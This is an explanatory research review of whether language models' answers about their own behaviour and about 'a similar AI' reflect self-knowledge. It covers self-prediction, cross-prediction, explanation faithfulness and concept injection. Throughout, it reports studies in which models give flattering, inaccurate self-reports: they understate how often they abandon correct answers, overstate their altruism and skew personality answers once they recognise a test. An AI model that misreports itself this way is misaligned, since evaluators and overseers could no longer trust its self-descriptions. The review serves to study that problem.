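# What AI models' answers about "a similar AI" measure: evidence from self-prediction and prediction by other models

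## What are self-reports and third-person questions, and what could the answers measure?

People who want to know how a language model will behave can test it or ask it. Testing is the standard method, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may face. Tests of long tasks with tools are also expensive to build. Asking takes only one short prompt, but it is less clear what the answer is evidence of.

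Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user replies that a different option is right. Before any such exchange, a researcher can ask the model, "Out of 100 such situations, in how many would you abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back?" The researcher can also ask the same question with "a typical capable AI assistant" in place of "you". The model's answer to the first question is a *self-report*. The second question is a *third-person question*, which asks how some other AI would behave. That other AI may be "a similar AI", a named model, or AI assistants in general. A third-person question about AI assistants or agents in general is also called a *generic question*.

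Blandfort and Pawar asked nine models from six labs pairs of questions like this. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, they print the answers about one subject in the knowledge test they used. It answered 0% for "you" and 0% for a capable AI assistant. The model could have consulted its own tendencies both times, or a general picture of AI assistants both times. The matching answers fit both explanations equally well.

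### Scoring an answer against behavior

To judge such answers, researchers must also measure the behavior itself. For the pushback test, Blandfort and Pawar used 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After the model answered, the user insisted on another option. A *condition* is one situation type in a behavioral test, here one MMLU subject. The *measured rate* is how often the behavior occurs in that condition, here the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. A model that gets 16 of 20 law questions right and then abandons 4 of those answers has a measured rate of 25% for law. Abandoning one more would raise the rate to 31%, so measured rates are themselves noisy. Blandfort and Pawar drop the cases where this noise obscures the differences between conditions.

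Two numbers describe how good the predictions are. *Correlation*, written r, measures whether predicted rates rise and fall together with measured rates across conditions. It ranges from +1 for a perfect match, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a reversed one. In the pushback test, a high correlation means the model predicts more caving in the subjects where more caving happens.

*Signed bias* is the average of predicted rate minus measured rate over C conditions, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - y_i)$. A negative value means the predictions were too low on average. In the pushback test, the self-reports had a signed bias of −0.08, so the models underestimated their own rate by an average of eight percentage points. When asked the generic question, they put the rate for AI assistants an average of five points above their own measured rate, a signed bias of +0.05.

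Predictions can correlate well with measured rates and still have a large bias. For example, predicted rates of 2%, 4% and 6% against measured rates of 20%, 40% and 60% give a perfect correlation but a signed bias of −36 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's self-report was 0% for every subject, so its correlation is undefined because the answers don't vary.

### Desirability bias in self-reports

Survey researchers are familiar with self-reports that understate bad behavior. They use the term *desirability bias* for the tendency to give answers that make the answerer look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for it in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, that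 psychologists commonly measure. They varied how many items a model saw in one prompt and started a new session for each batch. As the batch grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Llama 3's scores moved by 0.98 as the batch grew from one item to ten.

The models apparently detected that they were taking a personality test. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. Rewriting the items in the negative cut the shift in scores roughly in half, so a habit of agreeing with whatever an item states can't explain all of it.

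That experiment shows answers shifting in a flattering direction but doesn't compare them with what the models do. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) makes that comparison for altruism. On average, the 24 models it tested claimed to act altruistically 77.5% of the time but did so 65.6% of the time, and 18 of them overstated their altruism by more than five points. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for impulsiveness. All 25 models it tested rated themselves in the lower half of the scale, but most leaned toward the impulsive choice in scenarios derived from the questionnaire's statements.

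The format of the question also affects the answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play personas with known traits and fill in the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The scores differed greatly between the two on ordinary rating scales, but the difference was substantially smaller when each item made the model compare two statements that were about equally desirable. This measures how much a format lets a model present itself favorably when told to, which isn't quite the same as how much it does so unprompted.

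Researchers probably can't correct for the bias in self-reports by subtracting a constant, because the evidence suggests that self-reports correlate weakly with behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behavior. Across the 25 models, self-report and human rating correlated at 0.09 on average. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14, so the models that described themselves as careful were rated no more careful than the others.

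Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured sycophancy (going along with others' views) in 11 models. Stated intention and behavior had a correlation of +0.47 when both came from the same conversation. The correlation collapsed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, most likely because the model's earlier answer was no longer in its input to influence its behavior. A researcher who asks a model about pushback and then pushes back in the same conversation may therefore be measuring whether the model stays consistent with its earlier answer.

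### Why researchers ask about another AI

Surveys of people have long used third-person questions. *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993), a consumer research paper, describes them as a common way in marketing and other social sciences to get around respondents' wish to avoid embarrassment. Bribery surveys routinely ask managers what "a typical firm in your line of business" pays officials, so that the managers don't have to admit to a crime. *Can Indirect Questioning Induce Honest Responses on Bribery Experience Surveys?*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, acknowledges that this helps to some extent but questions whether it solves the problem.

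The problem is large in people. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compare what people report with individual records. In one study, on business tax in Uganda, self-reports missed 85 of every 100 evaders. The paper attributes misreporting to fear of material consequences, a wish to look good to others, and a wish to look good to oneself. Third-person wording is one of its suggestions for addressing the last of these.

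None of the three applies neatly to a language model. Okada and colleagues point instead to fine-tuning that makes models helpful and inoffensive, and Contreras suggests that this training shapes how models describe themselves without making those descriptions match what they do. If the training has mainly shaped sentences about "I", a question about another AI might avoid its effects. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, offers some support for this idea. It cites work in which models avoided less desirable values such as hedonism in direct self-reports but revealed them under indirect prompts.

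In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven models to rate short descriptions of job applicants, tenants and workers. This method reduces desirability bias in people because it masks the purpose of the study, but it did not reduce it in the models. Models with instruction training rated marginalized groups more favorably, while less explicit tests still found bias against the same groups. The questions were about people, not other AIs, so the result doesn't refute third-person questions, but it does mean we can't assume that a survey method that works on humans will work on models.

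### Three readings of the answer

Suppose a model answers 0 out of 100 when asked about itself and 30 out of 100 when asked about a typical capable AI assistant. What does the 30 measure?

The answer may be a *disguised self-report*, an answer to a third-person question that draws on the answering model's own dispositions. On this reading, the model estimates that it would itself give in about 30 times in 100, and being asked about another AI allowed it to report that number. Survey practice with people often makes a similar assumption. For example, the American Marketing Association's *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers* bases one type of indirect question on people's habit of projecting their own behavior onto others.

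The answer may instead reflect a *general belief*, which is what the model believes about AI systems as a class, regardless of which model is answering. Training text contains many discussions of chatbots that give in to users. A model could produce "30" from that material alone, just as it could estimate how often typical drivers exceed the speed limit.

The answer may also be a mixture of self-report and general belief. We can simplify this as $a = w\,s + (1-w)\,g$, where s is the rate that the model's own dispositions suggest, g is its general belief, and w is the weight on the self. A disguised self-report has w = 1, and a general belief has w = 0. An answer of 30 fits s = 30 with w = 1, g = 30 with w = 0, or s = 10 and g = 50 with equal weights, so we can't tell these cases apart from one answer. Blandfort and Pawar describe one way a mixture could arise: a model that reads an actual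 test question starts to process it as if answering, and traces of that processing can affect its prediction whichever AI the question names.

Each misreading leads to different errors. Suppose the 30 is a disguised self-report, but a company takes it for a general belief that assistants tend to cave. The company then relies on the self-report of 0 for this particular model and deploys the model where users argue a lot, having discarded the only useful evidence it had about it. It may also apply the 30 to other vendors' models, though the answer carried no information about them.

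If the 30 is a general belief but the company takes it for a disguised self-report, the company will conclude that the model gives in 30% of the time and answered 0 to hide this. The measured rate might be 5% or 70%. If a second model answers 60 to the same question, the company will rank it as twice as likely to give in, although the two models may differ only in what they have learned about AI. If the answer mixes self-report and general belief, either policy is wrong by an amount that depends on w, which the company doesn't know.

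Human surveys have the same ambiguity. In a survey of US households that Faunalytics summarizes in *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, 15.6% of the public said that low meat prices matter more to them than the well-being of farm animals, and 67.5% said this is true of the average American. Faunalytics attributes the gap to desirability bias in the direct answers. But the gap could also arise if respondents answered honestly about themselves and underestimated how much other Americans care about farm animals.

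The wording of the question could also create a gap between a model's answers about itself and its answers about another AI. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to answer "would you" questions with a statement of policy ("I would not", hence exactly 0), while they answer questions about a typical assistant with an estimate of frequency. A higher number for the other AI may therefore reflect a different kind of answer rather than a franker self-description.

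### The inference from self-knowledge

A disguised self-report is useful only if the model has some information about itself. Researchers test for this by comparing two kinds of prediction. In *self-prediction*, a model predicts its own behavior, as when Llama-3.3-70B estimates how often it abandons correct answers to law questions. In *cross-prediction*, one model predicts another's behavior, as when GPT-5.5 makes the same estimate about Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers compare both predictions with the same measured rate.

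If a model predicts itself better than an outside predictor does, one possible cause is *privileged access*, a source of information about the model that it can use and an outside predictor with the same evidence cannot. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct self-report without privileged access. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else in the room. The paper therefore requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. A model that forecasts its caving from a published table of its past rates doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does a model that reasons soundly about how systems like itself behave. Its forecast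 may still be accurate if it behaves like other assistants, so accuracy alone doesn't show which source an answer came from.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses and found that each model did so better than a second model fine-tuned on the same facts about it. One could infer that a model's answer about "a similar AI" is really about itself, but only by assuming that the model answers such questions from whatever it knows best. If that inference were right, the 30 in the pushback example would be the model's own rate, free of the bias that pushed the self-report to 0.

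The inference assumes two things that the finding does not show. The first is that the model's self-knowledge extends from properties of a single reply, such as its second character, to how often it caves across many exchanges. The second is that the model uses that knowledge when the question is about another AI, which it might not do even if it predicts itself well.

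## Do models predict themselves better than other models predict them?

Binder and colleagues compared self-prediction with cross-prediction for GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Self-prediction was clearly better for three of the four, but only on questions about very short outputs and only after the researchers had trained the models to answer such questions.

### Asking a model about its own output

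The researchers first give a model an ordinary prompt. For example, they show it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and ask for the next country, and the model answers "Togo". They run the model at temperature 0, so it gives its most probable answer instead of one drawn at random.

In a separate conversation, the researchers then show the model the same prompt and ask what the second character of its response would have been if someone had asked it this. The correct prediction is "o", because the model's actual answer was "Togo". A model that would have answered "Peru" should predict "e".

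The researchers ask about a property of the output, such as its second letter, because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer the prompt. They also don't let the model write out any reasoning, because a model that could first write "Togo" would only have to read off the second letter.

Some of the properties concern the text of the output, such as its first, second or third character or word, whether it starts with a vowel, or whether a number is even. Others concern the model's choices, such as whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option in a business dilemma, or whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be one of two named options.

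The researchers then trained each model further, or fine-tuned it, on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct answer about that model's behavior. The prompts came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, dilemmas about wealth, dilemmas about power, and science questions. Six other datasets, used only for testing, contained story sentences, sequences of animals, lists of English words, dilemmas about short-term gains, dilemmas about self-preservation, and questions from MMLU, the knowledge test that Blandfort and Pawar also used. The properties were the same in training and testing, so the models had to answer familiar kinds of questions about unfamiliar material.

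Binder and colleagues judged the scores against a baseline of always guessing the most common answer, which requires no insight into particular prompts. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" scores 80%. They calculated this baseline separately for each model, dataset and property.

Before fine-tuning, the models were poor at predicting themselves. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, Llama 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%, which is about what guessing the most common answer achieves. After fine-tuning, the scores on the held-out datasets were 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%.

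Part of this improvement comes from trained models refusing less often. Models without the training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, often by stating that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction. But refusals probably don't explain the whole improvement. The researchers also checked whether each untrained model's predictions fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior, and for most models they found no notable difference. The predictions of GPT-4o and Llama 70B did fit their own behavior better, but only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only barely.

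The experiment provides only limited evidence about ordinary use, because a commercial chatbot asked what it or a similar AI would do has usually not been fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of self-prediction. The fine-tuning may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one, but the models showed little of it before the training.

### Adding a second predictor

Improvement after training isn't evidence of privileged access. A model could learn from its 30,000 examples that it tends to continue lists of animals with "lion", for instance, but any other model could learn this about it from the same examples.

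Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about Llama 70B, with the same number and mix of examples that Llama 70B had received about itself. Both models then predicted Llama 70B's behavior on the held-out datasets. Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior slightly, so the researchers trained GPT-4o on the answers that Llama 70B gave after its own fine-tuning. This should have given GPT-4o a small advantage, because its training answers came from the same version of Llama 70B that it had to predict.

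Llama 70B still predicted itself much better than GPT-4o did, with 48.5% accuracy against 31.8%. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, against 36.6% for Llama 70B. General ability can't explain Llama 70B's advantage in predicting itself, because GPT-4o is the more capable model overall. It could explain GPT-4o's advantage in predicting itself, so it was important to test both directions.

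GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its advantage over outside predictors was just 0.8 percentage points, and it disappeared on the datasets used for training. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out both an answer and a property of that answer in a single step.

To test whether the outside model needed more examples, the researchers trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama 70B's behavior. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then stopped improving. When GPT-4o was trained to predict GPT-4, its accuracy also leveled off, at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

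These results are good evidence that the self-predicting model used something that the examples didn't supply, but they don't quite establish privileged access in the strict sense. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts that a model could not derive from its training data. A full test would therefore give the outside predictor all of the first model's training data, but they assume that examples of behavior are a fair substitute. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also recounts a rival explanation of the gap, which is that models may predict any similar model well, and every model is most similar to itself.

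### Probabilities and changed behavior

Two further tests ask whether the self-predictions follow the model's actual behavior more closely than the lessons alone would allow.

The first concerns *calibration*, which here means how closely the predicted probability of a behavior matches its actual probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the model's most probable answer, so neither predictor was trained on the other possibilities.

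The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the two sets of probabilities. For Llama 70B's second characters on the animal sequences, the average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training. Self-prediction training reduced it to 8.7 points. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama 70B had a gap of 21.3 points. It would be hard to reach a gap of 8.7 points using only a list of top answers and no other information about the model.

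The result is less consistent for choices than for characters. When predicting whether a response would take a particular ethical stance, GPT-4o was off by 6.9 points about itself, while the outside predictor was off by 42.4. But Llama 70B was off by 25.3 points about itself, more than the outside predictor's 19.5. This exception deserves some weight because questions about stances are closer to what people usually want to know about an AI than questions about characters are.

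For the second test, the researchers changed the behavior of the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions. This also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its behavior on those. If GPT-4o had merely memorized facts about itself during the first training, it should have kept predicting its old behavior. Instead, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

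The difference is largest where there are only two possible answers. On ethical stances, the predictions matched the new behavior in 76% of cases and the old behavior in 24%. Results were similarly strong for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B. Models also began to get worse at predicting themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change their behavior.

### Self-simulation

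Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could use *self-simulation* to predict, for example, the second character of a response it hasn't given. On this account, the model internally works out what it would answer, and then the relevant property of that answer, before it writes anything.

Their example is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". A language model processes text through many layers before it produces each piece of output. If the model is asked for the second character of the completion, its earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", just as they would if it were completing the sentence. Later layers would then extract the "u", and the model would output only that letter.

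This is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the researchers didn't look inside the models to confirm it, but it fits several of the results. It explains why the predictions shifted when the behavior shifted, since a changed model would simulate its new answer. It also explains the calibration, if the model simulates a range of possible answers along with their probabilities.

The pattern of errors also fits this explanation. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third word 8.6%. To predict the third word, the model would have to work out the first two without writing them down, and it may not have enough layers to do that.

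Self-simulation could be much simpler than self-reflection. A trained model might treat the hypothetical question as a roundabout way of asking, "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" It would name the next country, take the second letter, and be right about itself because it names the same country each time. A second model would often be wrong because it would name a different country.

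Even this simple method yields facts about the model that an outsider would struggle to supply, such as whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option. But the method doesn't use the word "you", so the answer is about the model only because the model is the one answering.

### Where the advantage disappears

If models predict themselves by simulating a short answer, they should have trouble predicting long ones. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether their review of a movie would be positive, what they would name the main character of a story, and how long a response would be. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

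The sycophancy result is the most relevant to the pushback example in the previous section. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then ask whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" After training on its own record of such exchanges, Llama 70B predicted correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same record, scored 76.5%. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction when they asked whether an opinion in the prompt would sway the model.

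It seems that another model could learn whatever Llama 70B could predict about its own caving. Perhaps models cave in recognizable circumstances, such as on hard questions, and any capable predictor can learn the pattern from a record of past exchanges. A company that wants to know how often its assistant gives in to users might then do as well by training a different model on the assistant's past conversations as by training the assistant to describe itself.

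Training GPT-4o to predict itself on simple questions involving letters, words and choices also did not make it significantly better at predicting its response to "Are you sure?" The trained model was no better at predicting whether its answers would be correct. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks without having to predict itself. It improved only on a part of the test that closely resembles its self-prediction training, where its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

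In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on more realistic questions about their behavior, namely whether an edit to a prompt would change it. They don't claim that the resulting accuracy comes from privileged access.

The evidence of self-knowledge is strong when models predict the second character of a country's name. But this experiment found no evidence that models predict their own caving under pressure better than other models do, and caving is what a user might ask "a similar AI" about.

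### The question said "you" to both predictors

When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, they used the same wording as for self-prediction. They asked GPT-4o what "you" would answer, rather than what Llama 70B would answer, and trained it to give Llama 70B's answers. They argue in a footnote that tens of thousands of examples should be enough for the outside model to learn the pattern anyway.

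A reader of the paper's first version objected that this could put the outside model at a disadvantage, since the question's premise was literally false. The reader suggested training models to predict "model X", even when model X is the model itself, to see how the results change. The researchers replied that this was a good point, and that they had assumed the effect would disappear with enough examples but hadn't tested it.

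In the published version of the paper, Binder and colleagues tested half of this proposal. They again trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4, but replaced "you" with "another model" in the questions, and accuracy barely changed. The table shows the results by which model answered and whether the question said "you" or "another model".

| Who predicts GPT-4's behavior | Question about "you" | Question about "another model" |
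|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | no result reported |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The bottom row shows that GPT-4o did no better when the question was worded accurately, so unfair wording doesn't explain why it did worse than GPT-4.

The empty cell is the one that matters for third-person questions. To fill it, the researchers would have had to ask GPT-4 about "another model" and check whether its answers still fit GPT-4. If accuracy had stayed near 48.6%, that would suggest that GPT-4 draws on its own behavior no matter which model the question names. A drop to around 35% would suggest that it stops using its self-knowledge when the question is about another model. The experiment is well known for the comparison in the left-hand column, between two models given the same wording. That comparison can't show what happens when the same model is asked about a different subject.

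### Do a model's own explanations predict it better?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for self-knowledge by asking models to explain their decisions, then measuring how much each model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do next. They didn't fine-tune the models or ask them to predict their own behavior.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs from the first in one or two features, such as age or blood pressure. A separate model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer about the second patient. It guesses once with only the first model's answer about the first patient, and once with the explanation too. If the first model stressed the first patient's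 age in its explanation and the second patient is much younger, the explanation should help the predictor see that the answer might change.

The measure is called *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}}{1 - \text{accuracy without explanation}}$$

The top of the fraction is the improvement from the explanation, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the predictors were right 70.4% of the time without the explanations and 81.2% with them. The explanations raised accuracy by 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, which gives an NSG of 36.5%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative NSG would mean that they misled the predictors.

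Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers. NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

Any sensible explanation of the case might help the predictor, even one that contains no self-knowledge. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They compared the three strongest models in each family.

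| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, and the advantage remained, at 0.8 to 4.4 points, when the researchers included all 18 models. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, and predictors were right only about one percentage point more often with the model's own explanation. Most of what makes these explanations useful is apparently shared by capable models.

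The advantage also varied with the subject. It was 4.6 points for predicting breast cancer recurrence but only 0.9 for the moral dilemmas, where explanations were least useful overall. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would stay on course again. For the ten models whose figures the paper lists, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

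Written reasoning is one possible source of the advantage. Many of these models reason at length before they answer, and a model can use that text when it explains itself, while an outside model doesn't see it. But Mayne and colleagues point out that the Gemma models don't reason this way and still had an advantage. GPT-5.2 also had one with its reasoning switched off. Its explanations beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8.9 points in that setting, though the margin of error was wide, from 4.5 to 13.2.

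The researchers conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, but their comparison is easier for the self-explaining model to win than the one Binder and colleagues ran. In that earlier experiment, the outside model had studied thousands of examples of its target's behavior, whereas the outside model here had studied none. It had only given the same answer about one patient and explained its own reasons for that answer. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and each model's reasons will then be the better guide to its own next answer. An outside model that had studied the other model's behavior might predict it just as well as it predicts itself. To test this, the researchers would have had to show the outside model a record of the other model's decisions and ask it to explain them.

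## Does the advantage come from self-knowledge or from similarity?

Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, and concluded that Llama 70B had information about itself that GPT-4o lacked. But Llama 70B could be predicting every model, including itself, by assuming that the model would answer as Llama 70B does. It would then predict GPT-4o badly, its close relatives better, and itself best, because it is most similar to itself. It would appear to have special knowledge of itself even though it used the same method for every model.

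Comparing near-identical models can distinguish the two explanations. If Llama 70B has special information about itself, it should predict itself better than it predicts a near-copy, whereas if its advantage comes from similarity, it should predict both about equally well. Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies or generations, so their results fit either explanation.

### Two measures of a model's preferences

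Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a self-advantage in 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They didn't train any of the models to predict itself. They chose grammar and word prediction because researchers can measure a model's preferences there from the probability it assigns to a piece of text, without asking it anything. That probability is by definition how likely the model is to produce the text.

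For the *direct measure*, the researchers took two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and compared their probabilities:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A positive number means that the model is more likely to write the first sentence, and a larger number means a stronger preference.

For the *prompted measure*, called ΔMeta, they asked the model which of the two sentences was better English, with "1" and "2" as the answers. They compared the probabilities of the two answers in the same way and averaged over both orders of the sentences, in case the model favored whichever came first. They used eight wordings of the question, some of which asked about one sentence at a time.

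The direct measure corresponds to the measured rate in the pushback example, and the prompted measure to the model's answer. The researchers correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of all 21 models, including its own. If models introspect, each model's prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of even a very similar model.

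### The regression for a "same model" effect

To test this, the researchers used two measures of how similar two models are. First, they sorted pairs of models by how closely they are related. The closest were OLMo models that differ only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting state before training. Next came the base and instruction-trained versions of one model, then other models from the same family, then unrelated models. Second, they correlated the two models' direct preferences, which doesn't require knowing where the models came from.

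They then combined both in a regression, which we can write as:

$$\text{fit}(A,B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \gamma_{\text{relation}(A,B)}$$

Here fit(A,B) is the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences, and similarity(A,B) is the correlation between their direct preferences. The last term, γ, is zero when A and B are the same model. For any other relation between them, it is the difference in fit that remains after accounting for similarity. If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, fit would be lower than similarity predicts for every other relation, and γ would be negative.

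The first experiment used pairs of sentences from linguistics datasets. The researchers kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since a pair that every model judges alike can't show whose preferences an answer fits. The table gives the results as differences from a model's fit to itself.

| How B is related to A | Difference in fit, by relation alone | Difference after accounting for similarity (γ) |
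|---|---|---|
| Same model with a different random seed | not significant | not significant |
| Base and instruction-trained versions | not significant | not significant |
| Same family | not significant | +0.05 |
| Unrelated | −0.03 | +0.05 |

A model's answers about grammar fit its near-copy about as well as they fit the model itself. They fit unrelated models slightly worse, but by less than the difference in similarity would predict. For example, the regression's similarity coefficient was 0.10, so the answers should fit a model with a similarity of 0.2 worse by 0.08 than they fit the model itself, whose similarity is 1. The +0.05 reduces this gap to 0.03. So there was no sign of a "same model" effect, and the two significant differences in the last column are in the opposite direction from what privileged access would produce.

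In the second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continues a text. Real text from Wikipedia and news articles has a correct answer, which pushes all models toward the same choice and makes a self-advantage hard to see. So the researchers also used nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where a model has little basis for choosing except its own tendencies. Similarity again predicted the fit in all four datasets, with no additional advantage for the model itself. Analyzing only the largest models didn't change the result in either experiment.

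### How far the result reaches

The prompted answers were informative, because the models were accurate on both measures of grammar and similar models' answers matched one another more closely. But the correlation between prompted and direct preferences was weak, never exceeding 0.25 even within one model, so a self-advantage would be hard to detect.

The questions were also about English, not about the model, so a model that answered correctly while ignoring its own leanings was following instructions. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) adds that a model may use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce one, and that the case against introspection here rests on null results. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models or other settings might give a positive result.

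They attribute the conflict with Binder and colleagues to the earlier experiment's design, which fine-tuned models to predict themselves and didn't control for similarity. Researchers could settle the matter by training two near-identical models on one model's record and checking whether the model that produced the record still predicts it better than the other does.

An advantage from similarity is also compatible with self-simulation, the idea that a model predicts its answer by internally working it out. If Llama 70B predicts the second letter of its answer by first thinking of "Togo", a near-copy that would also answer "Togo" can predict Llama 70B in the same way. The method accurately predicts any model that would give the same answer.

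### Can models report their own temperature?

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Comșa and Shanahan had earlier asked models to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low, and had counted one model's apparently correct report as a simple form of introspection.

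Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but varied the request by asking for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine requests three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 runs per model. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, even when the actual setting was the opposite.

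The researchers then compared three ways of judging the temperature. In *self-reflection*, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same response. In *within-model prediction*, the same model judged the sentence in a new conversation, which described it only as the output of a language model. In *across-model prediction*, a different model did this. The comparison used only sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) or high ones (1.5 or above), so guessing would be right about half the time. None of the three methods did better than guessing, and self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by another model.

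This is good evidence that these models can't report their temperature, but it does little to support the similarity explanation, since there was no self-advantage to explain. Temperature is also an unpromising test of self-knowledge, because the software applies it after the network has computed the probabilities of the possible next words. The network's only evidence of the temperature is therefore the words that come out, which any other model can also read.

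### Injected concepts and "another AI model"

A fairer test would be to ask a model about something inside its own network. In *concept injection*, researchers change a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. For example, they record the activity while the model reads prompts about bread and subtract its activity on neutral prompts. They add the difference to the model's activity while it answers a question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location.

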